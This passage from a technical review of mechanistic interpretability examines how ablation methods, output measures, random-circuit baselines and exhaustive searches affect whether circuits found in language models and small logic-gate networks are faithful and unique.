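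Work on larger trained models has confirmed that a circuit's score can depend heavily on the ablation method. Bayat Makou and colleagues used resampling to find their copying circuits. Under mean ablation, the circuits' accuracy was only 14–68%, and under zero ablation the circuits from the larger Pythia models failed almost completely. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, also uses resampling. Under mean ablation, its 64-edge docstring circuit in Gemma-3-1B and 512-edge one in Llama-3.2-3B both scored 0.00, while a 512-edge one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92.

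These circuits may fail because they lack general machinery that resampling leaves running, as the argument about tasks suggests, or because resampled edges leak information about the answer itself, as Yu and colleagues suspect. The results from *Circuit Condensation* fit the first explanation fairly well, because most of the circuits that survived a change of ablation kept most of the graph and so relied less on replacement values. But the results don't rule out leakage, which would also increase with the number of replaced edges.

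Researchers have not settled on a standard ablation method. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation because activation patching made good scores easier to get but produced less complete and less satisfying circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation to measure the effect of removing a circuit, then repeats its main experiments with mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value.

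### Accuracy, logit difference or the whole distribution

The choice of output measure can change the verdict on a circuit as much as the choice of ablation can. Yu and colleagues argue for task accuracy, the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer. They reject KL divergence because it penalises unrelated changes. They also object that raw logit differences do not reflect how people use language models, and that a few outliers can distort the average.

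Accuracy ignores margins. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.56 on each of two prompts. A circuit with a difference of 0.1 on both has perfect accuracy but recovers only 3% of the model's preference. Another circuit, with differences of 8.1 and −1, recovers almost 100% on average but gets the second prompt wrong. KL divergence would detect both failures, because neither circuit reproduces the model's probabilities.

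KL divergence and accuracy also disagree on real circuits. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, an IOI circuit from a method that prunes whole heads had a KL divergence of 0.05 and an accuracy of 99.2%. On factual questions such as naming a country's capital, ACDC's circuit had the same divergence but an accuracy of 0.1%. These divergences cover only the candidate answers, not the whole vocabulary. The top answer can change even when the divergence is small if the model favours that answer only narrowly.

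The right measure depends on the claim. Accuracy is enough to show that a circuit can do the task. Logit difference shows how much of the model's preference for one answer over another the circuit recovers, if researchers also report the spread between prompts. Claiming that the circuit behaves like the model requires something closer to KL divergence, at least over the relevant answers.

Normalising the score also creates a problem on less artificial tasks. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) looked for a separate circuit for each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Answers were scored by the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.17 on one question but 0.39 on its corrupted version, which should have been harder. A circuit that scored 0.09 then had a normalised faithfulness of 1.32, which suggests that it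 outperformed the model, although it did worse.

Their replacement measures the distance from the model in either direction:

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L_M - L_C}{L_M - L_{M'}}\right|,\, 1\right)$$

Here $L_M$ is the model's score on the question, $L_C$ is the circuit's, and $L_{M'}$ is the model's score on the corrupted question. The circuit above gets 0.68. This measure always lies between 0 and 1, but it still divides by the gap between the model's scores on the two questions. On another question with a gap of only 0.12, a circuit whose score differed from the model's by 0.14 got 0. With a gap of 0.8, the same error would have given about 0.8.

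### The inputs where circuit and model diverge most

Results vary widely between prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, measured how badly a circuit can fail on a single one. They tested the circuits for IOI, docstrings and year completion (the "greater-than" task). For each task, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and resampled all edges outside the circuit. They also ran the test on the original matched pairs, in which an IOI prompt and its corrupted counterpart share the same place and object.

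The table gives the KL divergence of the circuit from the model:

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| IOI | any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Docstring | any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Greater-than | any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

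When the model is almost certain of an answer, a divergence of 5 means that the circuit gives that answer a probability below 1%.

The matched IOI result is the clearest evidence of rare failures. The average is fairly low, but the maximum is 15 standard deviations above it. In one of the worst prompts, Alicia and Steven enjoy themselves at a hospital before Steven gives a kiss to someone. The model predicts "Alicia" but the circuit predicts "Steven", so the circuit fails at the task it is supposed to explain.

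Free pairing is a harsher test, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that it is fair because Wang and colleagues' explanation does not mention places or objects, so changing either should not affect the circuit. But free pairing raises the average IOI divergence almost ninefold, so its effect is not limited to a few hard cases. It also changes the task, because the rest of the model now supplies information about a different place or object. In the worst pair, the circuit's top answer is "them" rather than a name.

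The docstring failures have a similar cause. Seven of the ten worst pairs use the same corrupted prompt, whose function has parameters called "file", "filename" and "files". The circuit outputs "file" for all seven, although the function in the uncorrupted prompt has no parameter with that name.

The greater-than circuit is much more reliable, and its worst cases show why the choice of measure matters. In the worst free pair, the divergence is 5.31, yet the circuit and the model both give 95 as the most likely ending for a dispute that began in 1694. In the worst matched pair, the divergence is only 0.60, but the model's top answer for an event that began in 1520 is 30 and the circuit's is 21. All these answers are valid completions, so accuracy would detect no failure in either pair.

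For IOI, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. Three of the dataset's eight objects (ring, kiss and necklace) could count as romantic. They appear in eight of the ten worst matched prompts but only six of the ten worst free ones, and the other four all involve a basketball. Across all prompts, failures were also especially large for kisses and necklaces, but nobody has identified the components responsible. The twenty worst prompts all have the ABBA order, on which Miller and colleagues found lower scores, so the circuit might do better on a balanced set.

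The maxima in the table are the worst cases in a sample, and worse ones may exist. Percentiles are easier to bound, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show. In a sample of 1,049 independent pairs, the 99.5th percentile has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. The million pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts of each kind, so for this bound they count as about 1,000 independent pairs.

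### Statistical tests with random circuits as the reference

A faithfulness score means little without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore designed five statistical tests and applied them to the circuits for IOI, greater-than and docstrings, an induction circuit from a two-layer model, and two compiled Tracr circuits. Each test has a null hypothesis, which is rejected at the 5% significance level.

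The equivalence test is one of three strict tests. Its null hypothesis is that the circuit outscores the full model on half of the prompts, give or take 10 percentage points, and a circuit passes if the data do not reject this. None of the four circuits from trained models passed. Shi and colleagues report that the IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%. The test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scored negligibly lower than the model on every prompt would fail, while one with huge errors would pass if they went in each direction equally often.

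The independence test removes the circuit and runs the complement. The null hypothesis is that the complement's scores across prompts are statistically independent of the full model's. The test measures the dependence between the two lists of scores, then shuffles one list many times to see how much dependence arises by chance. Among the circuits from trained models, only the induction circuit passed, with $p = 0.67$. Failure does not prove that the complement can still do the task, since some prompts may produce higher scores in any version of the model. Passing is weak evidence of independence, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses real dependence.

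Shi and colleagues' minimality test checks a circuit for useless edges. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. They repeat this up to 10,000 times to find the range of changes that removing a presumably useless edge causes. The null hypothesis for each edge in the original circuit is that removing it changes the score more than at least 90% of these random removals do. If they reject this hypothesis for even one edge, after correcting for testing many edges, the circuit is not minimal.

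The induction circuit passed, while the IOI and greater-than circuits failed. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and 50% of the greater-than circuit's without much loss of faithfulness. The docstring result is unclear because the paper's main results list the circuit as minimal, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges stood out from the random ones.

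The IOI circuit's failure is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head matters. They tested heads after removing others, whereas Shi and colleagues removed one edge from an otherwise intact circuit. An edge to or from a backup head can look useless in the second kind of test, just as either of two heads looks useless when each can do the task alone.

The other two tests compare a circuit with random ones. To build a random circuit, Shi and colleagues add random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit has the required number of edges. In the sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the published circuit is more faithful than a random one less than 90% of the time. With 100 random circuits, the published one must be more faithful than at least 96 of them to reject this hypothesis. In the partial necessity test, the null hypothesis is that removing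 the published circuit does more damage than removing a random one in at most 90% of cases. The random circuits come either from the edges outside the published circuit or from the whole model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Size of random circuits beaten | More damaging to remove than random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | pass | pass | pass | not reported | not reported |
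| Induction | fail | pass | pass | 30% of model | yes |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail | 90% of model | yes |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail | 90% of model | yes |
| Docstring | fail | fail | unclear | 30% of model | only against the complement |

Beating random circuits that contain 90% of the model is easier than it sounds. If a task needs 50 particular edges, a random selection of 90% of all edges includes every one of them only about 0.5% of the time. The result establishes that the published circuits' faithfulness is not luck, but not that they are close to the best available circuits, and the strict tests suggest that most are not.

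In the removal test, resampling the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than resampling the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. Resampling the entire model gives its output on the corrupted prompt, but resampling only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts, and this mixture can evidently score worse than the corrupted prompt alone. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

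Later studies have mostly kept the random baseline and dropped the strict tests. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* used sets of attention heads and lowered the required win rate to 80%. Its IOI and greater-than circuits met this standard against random circuits up to about 60% of the model's size, and its docstring circuit met it against random circuits up to about 80%.

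Random circuits also do badly in larger models. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025), random circuits gave the right answer a probability of only 0.045 in Vicuna and 0.081 in Llama-3-8B. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared discovered and random circuits in GPT-2 and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, at the size where the discovered circuit first reached 85% faithfulness. The discovered circuits scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher, so the random ones recovered almost nothing. Because even a mediocre circuit would beat a baseline near zero, this comparison can only identify worthless circuits.

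Removing the circuit gives similar results. Across the eight models in *Circuit Condensation*, cutting the IOI circuit reduced median accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random edges left it at 0.98. Those models had extra training to concentrate the task in a few edges, so the difference should be larger than in an ordinary model.

Circuit discovery methods do not always outperform random edge selection. When Wu and Barez looked for circuits for single MMLU astronomy questions in Llama-3.2-1B, EAP-IG did no better than random selection until its circuits had about 100,000 edges, or 26% of the graph. They found much smaller circuits by also searching with paraphrases of each question and keeping the best circuit. These circuits had 1.3% of the edges and recovered about 60% of the model's performance on an MMLU question on average.

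## Counting every circuit in small networks and small groups of neurons

A circuit that outperforms random ones can still have equally good alternatives that no search has found. In a network with a few dozen connections, researchers can find all the equally good circuits by testing every candidate. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this for networks trained on logic gates. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) applied exhaustive testing to pretrained language models by limiting it to groups of twelve neurons.

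### Identifiability, and a network that computes XOR twice

Méloux and colleagues borrow the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if enough data would narrow it down to a single value. Suppose someone can only weigh two parcels together, on a slightly unreliable scale. Repeated weighing improves the estimate of the total, but if the total is 3 kg, parcels of 1 kg and 2 kg will always fit the data as well as two parcels of 1.5 kg. Telling these possibilities apart requires a different kind of measurement, such as weighing one parcel alone. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standards for a valid explanation.

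An invented network shows how this can fail. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its inputs are $a$ and $b$, and it has four hidden neurons:

$$p = \max(0, a-b) \qquad q = \max(0, b-a) \qquad r = a+b \qquad s = \max(0, a+b-1)$$

The output is $p + q + r - 2s$, and anything above ½ counts as 1.

| a | b | p | q | r | s | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
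| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting $r$ and $s$ leaves $p + q$, which still gives the right answer on every input by computing "a but not b, or b but not a". Deleting $p$ and $q$ instead leaves $r - 2s$, which also gives the right answer on every input, by computing "at least one, but not both". These two circuits are the same size and share no neurons. Of the 16 subsets of the four neurons, six get every input right: these two pairs, three of the four sets of three, and the whole network.

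Knowing the circuit is also not always enough to determine what its parts compute. The neuron $r$ takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so interpreting it as a logic gate requires choosing which values count as "on". If 1 and 2 both do, $r$ is an OR gate, and if only 2 does, it is an AND gate. In the circuit made of $r$ and $s$, only OR works, because with AND both neurons would be "off" for the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), which have different answers. In the whole network both interpretations work, because $p$ and $q$ already distinguish those inputs.

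### Two strategies and their standards

Méloux and colleagues sort mechanistic explanations by where the search starts. In the strategy they call "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit and then interpret it. The circuit has to have a low circuit error, the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the model:

$$1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[S(x) = g(x)]$$

Here $X$ is the set of test inputs, $S$ is the circuit, $g$ is the full model, and the bracket equals 1 when the circuit and the model give the same answer. For this test, the team deleted everything outside the circuit, so a circuit with zero error is a standalone circuit.

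The interpretation then has to be consistent. Translating the activations of earlier neurons into 0s and 1s and applying the proposed gate must give the same result as computing the next neuron with the network and translating its activation. The AND interpretation of $r$ failed this test in the two-neuron circuit.

In "what-then-where", researchers propose an algorithm and look for neurons that hold its intermediate values. To test a match, they run the network on one input but replace those neurons' activations with their values from another input. They make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether its output agrees with the network's. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree.

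In the invented network, suppose $p$ holds the step "a but not b" and $q$ holds "b but not a". If we run the network on (1, 0) but set $p$ to 0, its value on (0, 0), the algorithm's output changes to 0. The network's output is still 1, because $r$ contributes 1 to it. The algorithm and the network agree on 13 of the 16 pairings of inputs, so the IIA for $p$ is about 0.81. IIA detects a redundancy that circuit error misses, which raises the question of whether requiring a perfect IIA would leave only one algorithm.

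### The counts

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR and found 85 circuits with zero error. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The researchers also started from algorithms, listing 56 formulas for XOR made from AND, OR and NOT and testing two by hand. Both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The researchers found 159 ways to place these two formulas in the network, not counting those that were narrower versions of others.

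Circuits that differ by one connection are counted separately here, as in Geng and colleagues' counts, and so are interpretations that differ by one gate. Many of the 45,500 explanations are therefore probably very similar. The perfect IIA of two different formulas is more informative than the totals, because those formulas differ in their intermediate steps.

Although many explanations passed, working circuits are rare among all possible ones. A network of this size has 18 connections and so 262,144 subsets of connections, and only about one in 3,000 of these subsets is a perfect circuit.

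Méloux and colleagues then trained networks on various logic gates, with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The circuit-first strategy found a median of 38 explanations per network with two neurons per layer, and 910,000 with five. For the algorithm-first strategy, the medians were 8 and 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds, because the team tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components.

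By contrast, with three neurons per layer, the number of explanations fell as the team trained the network on more gates at once, up to four, and didn't change significantly beyond that. A network that uses the same few neurons for several gates presumably has less room for spare pathways. These results are hard to extrapolate to language models, which have far more neurons but also learn far more tasks.

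Training choices made less difference. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of interpretations, and had no significant effect on the algorithm-first counts. The team also varied the length of training, in case the extra explanations came from networks that had not quite learned the gate. They concluded that better training might reduce the number of explanations but was unlikely to leave just one.

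*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, also used small networks and Boolean tasks to look for the conditions that produce equivalent circuits. Wider hidden layers again led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Two techniques that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with having a unique circuit: L1 regularisation, which penalises large weights and pushes many of them to zero, and orthogonalisation, which makes weight vectors perpendicular to one another. This suggests that training sparser models may not be a reliable way to get unique circuits.

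Task complexity was a much better predictor. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway from input to output, yet the number of redundant circuits went up. This is a good reason not to treat the 85 XOR circuits as 85 mechanisms.

### Objections to the small networks

A network with a handful of neurons may be a poor guide to a language model. Méloux and colleagues partly address this by studying a larger network, which they trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It has two hidden layers of 128 neurons followed by three of 3 neurons. The wide layers have too many possible circuits to list, so they split the network in two and listed only the circuits in the narrow part, using the activations that the first part produced on real images. They found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these, combined with the intact first part, is a valid circuit for the whole network, which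 therefore has at least 3,209.

This shows that enlarging a network need not remove the problem. But the circuits the team counted all differ in a section about as small as the XOR network, so the experiment doesn't measure how many alternatives the wide layers contain. Méloux and colleagues also argue that anyone who believes the problem disappears at scale should explain why, which is reasonable but leaves open whether it does. Researchers can't enumerate every circuit in a whole language model, so they have to search deliberately for a second one.

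Another objection is that these circuits have to pass an easier test. Two binary inputs allow only 16 possible truth tables, and a circuit has to match one of them. A circuit for IOI has to work on thousands of prompts, any of which could expose a failure, and many tests compare both its top answer and its probabilities with the model's. But Méloux and colleagues required zero errors, while researchers usually accept a language model circuit that recovers 85% or 90% of the performance, which lets more candidates pass. The logic gate counts therefore can't be used to estimate whether IOI has more or fewer circuits.

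### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

Yavuz started from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. The model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" dropped to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. This shows that the 18 neurons affect the answer, but not whether all of them are needed or whether removing a different set would have had the same effect.

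To find out how such groups behave, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer is Simba and the final one is Scar. Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters each, using only the questions that a model could answer reliably.

For each question, Yavuz also ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and saved the activations. Yavuz then chose 12 neurons from the MLP blocks. Six were those that most reduced the logit lead of "Scar" over "Simba" when patched one at a time with their saved values. The other six had the next-highest estimated effects. Yavuz then patched every subset of the 12, for a total of $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ experiments per question. The answer counts as flipped if "Simba" ends up with a higher logit than "Scar".

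| Model | Questions | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Size of smallest flipping subset, by question | Flipped by two subsets with no shared neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons from the same layers never flipped an answer. Flipping an answer never took all 12 of the selected neurons, and in about half of the cases one or two were enough. The smallest subsets that flipped the Lion King answer had 4, 8 and 7 neurons in the three models, more than for most questions. In 17 of the 28 cases that the full group flipped, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer alone.

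Most of these 17 cases occurred when the model was less confident. When the right answer led by less than 4 logits, 13 of 15 cases had flipping subsets with no shared neuron, compared with 4 of 13 when the lead was larger. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after looking at the Qwen results. The comparison also mixes models and questions, and Qwen, which had the fewest separate subsets, tended to have the largest leads.

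Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly add up. In a typical question, a scaled sum of their individual effects explained 84–90% of the variation between subsets. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the 12 neurons contain many pairs of five-neuron sets that don't overlap. If the lead is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine out of 12 must overlap. The neurons and their effects are the same in both cases, and only the lead differs.

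Separate flipping subsets are therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms. They differ from the backup heads in the IOI circuit, some of which contribute more once the name movers are gone. Here, each neuron may simply contribute part of the effect, and the group may contribute more than the flip requires. The evidence for the subsets is also incomplete. Yavuz identified those with no shared neuron from logits alone, without having the model write out an answer. For the Lion King question in Qwen, Yavuz did have the model write out answers for four of the four-neuron subsets. Each produced "Simba", but all four included the same two neurons.

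### A group that depends on the ablation

A separate experiment shows how a count of alternatives can mislead. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm, and selected the 12 neurons that mattered most under zero ablation. Zeroing all 12 reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 reduced the lead by 24%. In eight of the original ten, the group contained two non-overlapping subsets, each with at least half the effect of the whole.

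The group looks like an important and redundant part of how the model recalls capitals when its activations are set to zero, but not when they are resampled. When Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, the lead barely moved. The activations are nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of only 0.12. Zeroing them removes a constant that the rest of the model relies on, and there is no sign that it removes anything about Paris.

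The neurons for the two-step questions passed this check, but patching them with values from an unrelated two-step question still removed a median of 85–92% of the lead, depending on the model. Values from the matching first-step question removed 152–189%, where anything over 100% means the lead reversed. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying "Simba".

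Yavuz does not claim that the flipping subsets are circuits. A circuit has to produce the model's answer with everything else ablated, whereas a flipping subset meets a much weaker requirement, since it only has to change the answer while the rest of the model keeps running. Several small groups could each change the answer from "Scar" to something else even if only one circuit could produce "Scar", so finding several flipping subsets would not show that the model has several circuits.

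The choice of neurons limits the results too. The counts cover only 12 of the many thousands of neurons in each model, and Yavuz picked them mainly for their individual effects. Even if all the flipping subsets among the 12 overlap with each other, there may be a separate one elsewhere in the model. The selection could also miss neurons that matter only in combination, such as the inputs to an OR gate.

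### Whether several explanations are a problem

Some researchers would accept several explanations as long as each one predicts the model's behaviour or helps control it. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and cite a precedent from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but make identical predictions. They suggest that uniqueness matters more to people who want an explanation to help them understand the model.

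This reply works well for Yavuz's groups, since anyone who wants to turn "Scar" into "Simba" can use whichever subset is convenient. It works less well for circuits, because two circuits that predict the same answers can lead to different predictions about everything else. In the invented XOR network, someone who believes that $p$ and $q$ are the mechanism will expect the network to fail without them, but it still works, using $r$ and $s$. The two formulations of mechanics never make conflicting predictions like this.

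*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) builds this dependence on the choice of predictions into a definition. It treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that has to answer questions about the network, and measures its average error as

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

A question $q$ might be "what is the output if this neuron is set to zero?", and $\mu$ specifies which questions to ask and how often. The true answer for the network $\mathfrak{C}$ is $q(\mathfrak{C})$, the explanation's answer is $S_e(q)$, and $D$ measures the difference between them. The task is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted explanations has the lowest possible error, where explanations count as the same if they differ only in ways that everyone agrees to ignore.

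In the earlier example of two heads, A and B, either of which can do the task alone, suppose that both copy a single input. The candidate explanations are "the output copies A", "the output copies B" and "the output is A or B", and the last is true. If the questions only concern ordinary runs, all three have an error of 0, and preferring the simplest explanation again leaves A and B tied. Suppose we add two questions, which ask for the output when the input is 1 and either A or B is turned off. The correct answer to both is 1. "Copies A" is wrong when A is off and "copies B" is wrong when B is off, so each has an error of ½ on the new questions, while "A or B" still has an error of 0.

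In this framework, asking more questions can only shrink the set of explanations that answer them all correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends asking about more kinds of intervention and, if several equally good explanations remain, reporting all of them. Reporting them all is practical for three explanations, but a list of 910,000 would be as hard to understand as the network.

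*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a 2026 LessWrong post, applied additional tests to candidate circuits in a small XOR network. Swapping activations between two inputs separated the best candidates when the swapped activations were outside the circuit, but not when they were inside it, where several candidates scored perfectly. One set of neurons scored highest both on whether the rest of the network was unable to restore the right answer by itself and on whether the right answer survived when the rest of the network was disturbed. But those neurons can be connected in several ways, and all the leading versions got the same scores, including pairs in which neither version's connections were a subset of the other's.

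## Searching a language model for a second circuit

After finding one circuit in a language model, a researcher can run the search again and discourage it from using the same edges. If the second circuit works as well as the first and shares little with it, the model has more than one circuit for the task. Chen and colleagues did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, mostly on GPT-2 small, to challenge the assumption that a model does a task with one circuit or nearly one. They call this assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis.

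### A higher price for edges already used

Chen and colleagues started from DiscoGP, which trains a mask on every edge and sets the edges it closes to zero. Each edge $e$ has an adjustable number $l_e$. The function $\sigma$ turns this number into a value between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the edge is open at a given step of training. DiscoGP keeps circuits small by penalising the average of these chances over the full set of edges $E$:

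$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \sigma(l_e)$$

For the second search, Chen and colleagues added the same penalty again, but only for the set $R$ of edges that an earlier circuit had used:

$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

The search then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}}$$

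where the $\lambda$s are weights, the fidelity term rewards the right answers, and the completeness term pushes the complement towards guessing. In effect, a new edge costs $\lambda_s$ and an old one costs $\lambda_s + \lambda_o$. If $\lambda_o$ were four times $\lambda_s$, reusing an edge would cost five times as much as opening a new one. The search can still reuse an edge, but only if nothing cheaper does the job.

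On IOI, this gave two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289, or 3.56% and 3.97% of the graph's edges. Each gave the right answer on every test prompt with all other edges set to zero, so each is a standalone circuit. They share 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either, an overlap of 4.1%.

For the 100% accuracy figure, a prompt counts as correct if the right name is more probable than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50% and the probabilities of all other words are ignored. Chen and colleagues also kept only prompts that GPT-2 gets right, so the test can't show whether A and B would make the same mistakes as the model, or as each other. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined whether circuits reproduce a model's errors, and tried to improve the match by replacing everything outside the circuit with learned constants. This helped some docstring circuits, but large gaps remained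 on IOI.

### How small is an overlap of 4.1%?

Chen and colleagues describe 4.1% as close to what chance would produce. But two random selections of 1,158 and 1,289 edges from 32,491 would share about

$$\frac{1158 \times 1289}{32491} \approx 46$$

edges, for an overlap of 1.9%. That number would typically vary by only six or seven, so 96 shared edges are twice the chance level and far too many to be luck.

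A and B share more edges than two random selections would, even though the second search favored edges outside the first circuit. If every edge had an equally good substitute, they should share fewer. Part of the excess may come from the shape of the graph, since a working circuit needs connected paths from input to output and some edges lie on many more of these paths than others. The shared edges are concentrated in the early layers, which is consistent with both this explanation and a common first stage in the computation.

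The overlap looks larger when measured in components instead of edges. Circuit A uses 67.7% of the model's components and B uses 73.0%, and 64.2% of the components found in either are in both. Two random selections of those sizes would give 54%. Chen and colleagues note that their method tried to reduce the number of edges, not components, and they conclude that the circuits differ mainly in how information flows between components. That conclusion is reasonable, but different connections between the same heads are weaker evidence of a second mechanism than different heads would be. One head can influence another directly or through other components, and swapping one route for the other changes the edges without necessarily changing what either head does.

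The pattern was similar for the other tasks. BLiMP is a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, and Chen and colleagues used six sets from it that differ only in the last word. The table gives some of their results, along with the overlap between two circuits from ordinary DiscoGP runs that differed only in their random starting point:

| Task | Example | Accuracy of the two circuits | Overlap with penalty | Overlap without penalty |
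|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "… John gave a drink to" Mary, not John | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% |
| Gender of a pronoun | "Margaret is describing" herself, not himself | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% |
| Number of a pronoun | "Ruth wasn't discussing" herself, not themselves | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% |
| Number of a noun | "This woman sees these" eyes, not eye | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% |
| BLiMP, combined | all six sets | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 26.4% |
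| Docstring | next parameter name | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% |

Circuits of the average sizes that Chen and colleagues report for the tasks other than IOI would overlap by 0.6% to 1.6% by chance. The observed overlaps are roughly four to ten times higher. In some cases the second circuit is a little worse than the first, which suggests that the replacement edges were not perfect substitutes.

Still, the comparison with ordinary runs supports part of their argument. Two ordinary runs of DiscoGP can overlap by 20%, ten times the chance level. The penalty reduces that overlap by half or more with little or no loss of accuracy, so much of it came from how the method searches and not from what the task requires. The overlap is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that the method is converging on a real circuit.

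### Twenty circuits and what they have in common

Chen and colleagues then ran the search twenty times per task. On IOI, the twenty circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 of these (0.15%) appeared in all twenty circuits. Without the penalty, 20 edges appeared in all the runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the runs do not converge on a common core.

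This ratio shrinks as circuits are added, because each new circuit can only enlarge the union and reduce the intersection. It can approach zero even if every pair of circuits shares many edges. The count of 11 shared edges is more informative. The expected number of edges shared by five random circuits of this size is below 0.001, and for twenty the chance of even one is negligible. Finding 11 edges in all twenty circuits, even though most of the searches penalized reuse, is a strong sign of a core.

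The twenty circuits also draw on a limited set of edges. Twenty random selections of the same average size would cover about 14,300 edges, almost twice as many as the union of the circuits. Of the 824 edges in the last circuit, 683 (83%) were already in at least one earlier circuit, compared with 22% for a random selection.

The twenty circuits overlap more than A and B do: the first two of the twenty share 213 edges, an overlap of 12.9%, compared with 4.1% for A and B. Neither A nor B is the same size as any of the twenty, so they came from a separate search, and their overlap is probably closer to the lowest the method can reach than to its usual result.

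In Pythia-160m, the penalty again reduced the number of common edges, from 50 to 39 on IOI. The circuits there were more than twice as large and only about 80% accurate. The low accuracy makes a second circuit less convincing as an explanation, and more circuits can meet a lower standard.

### Variation in ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning

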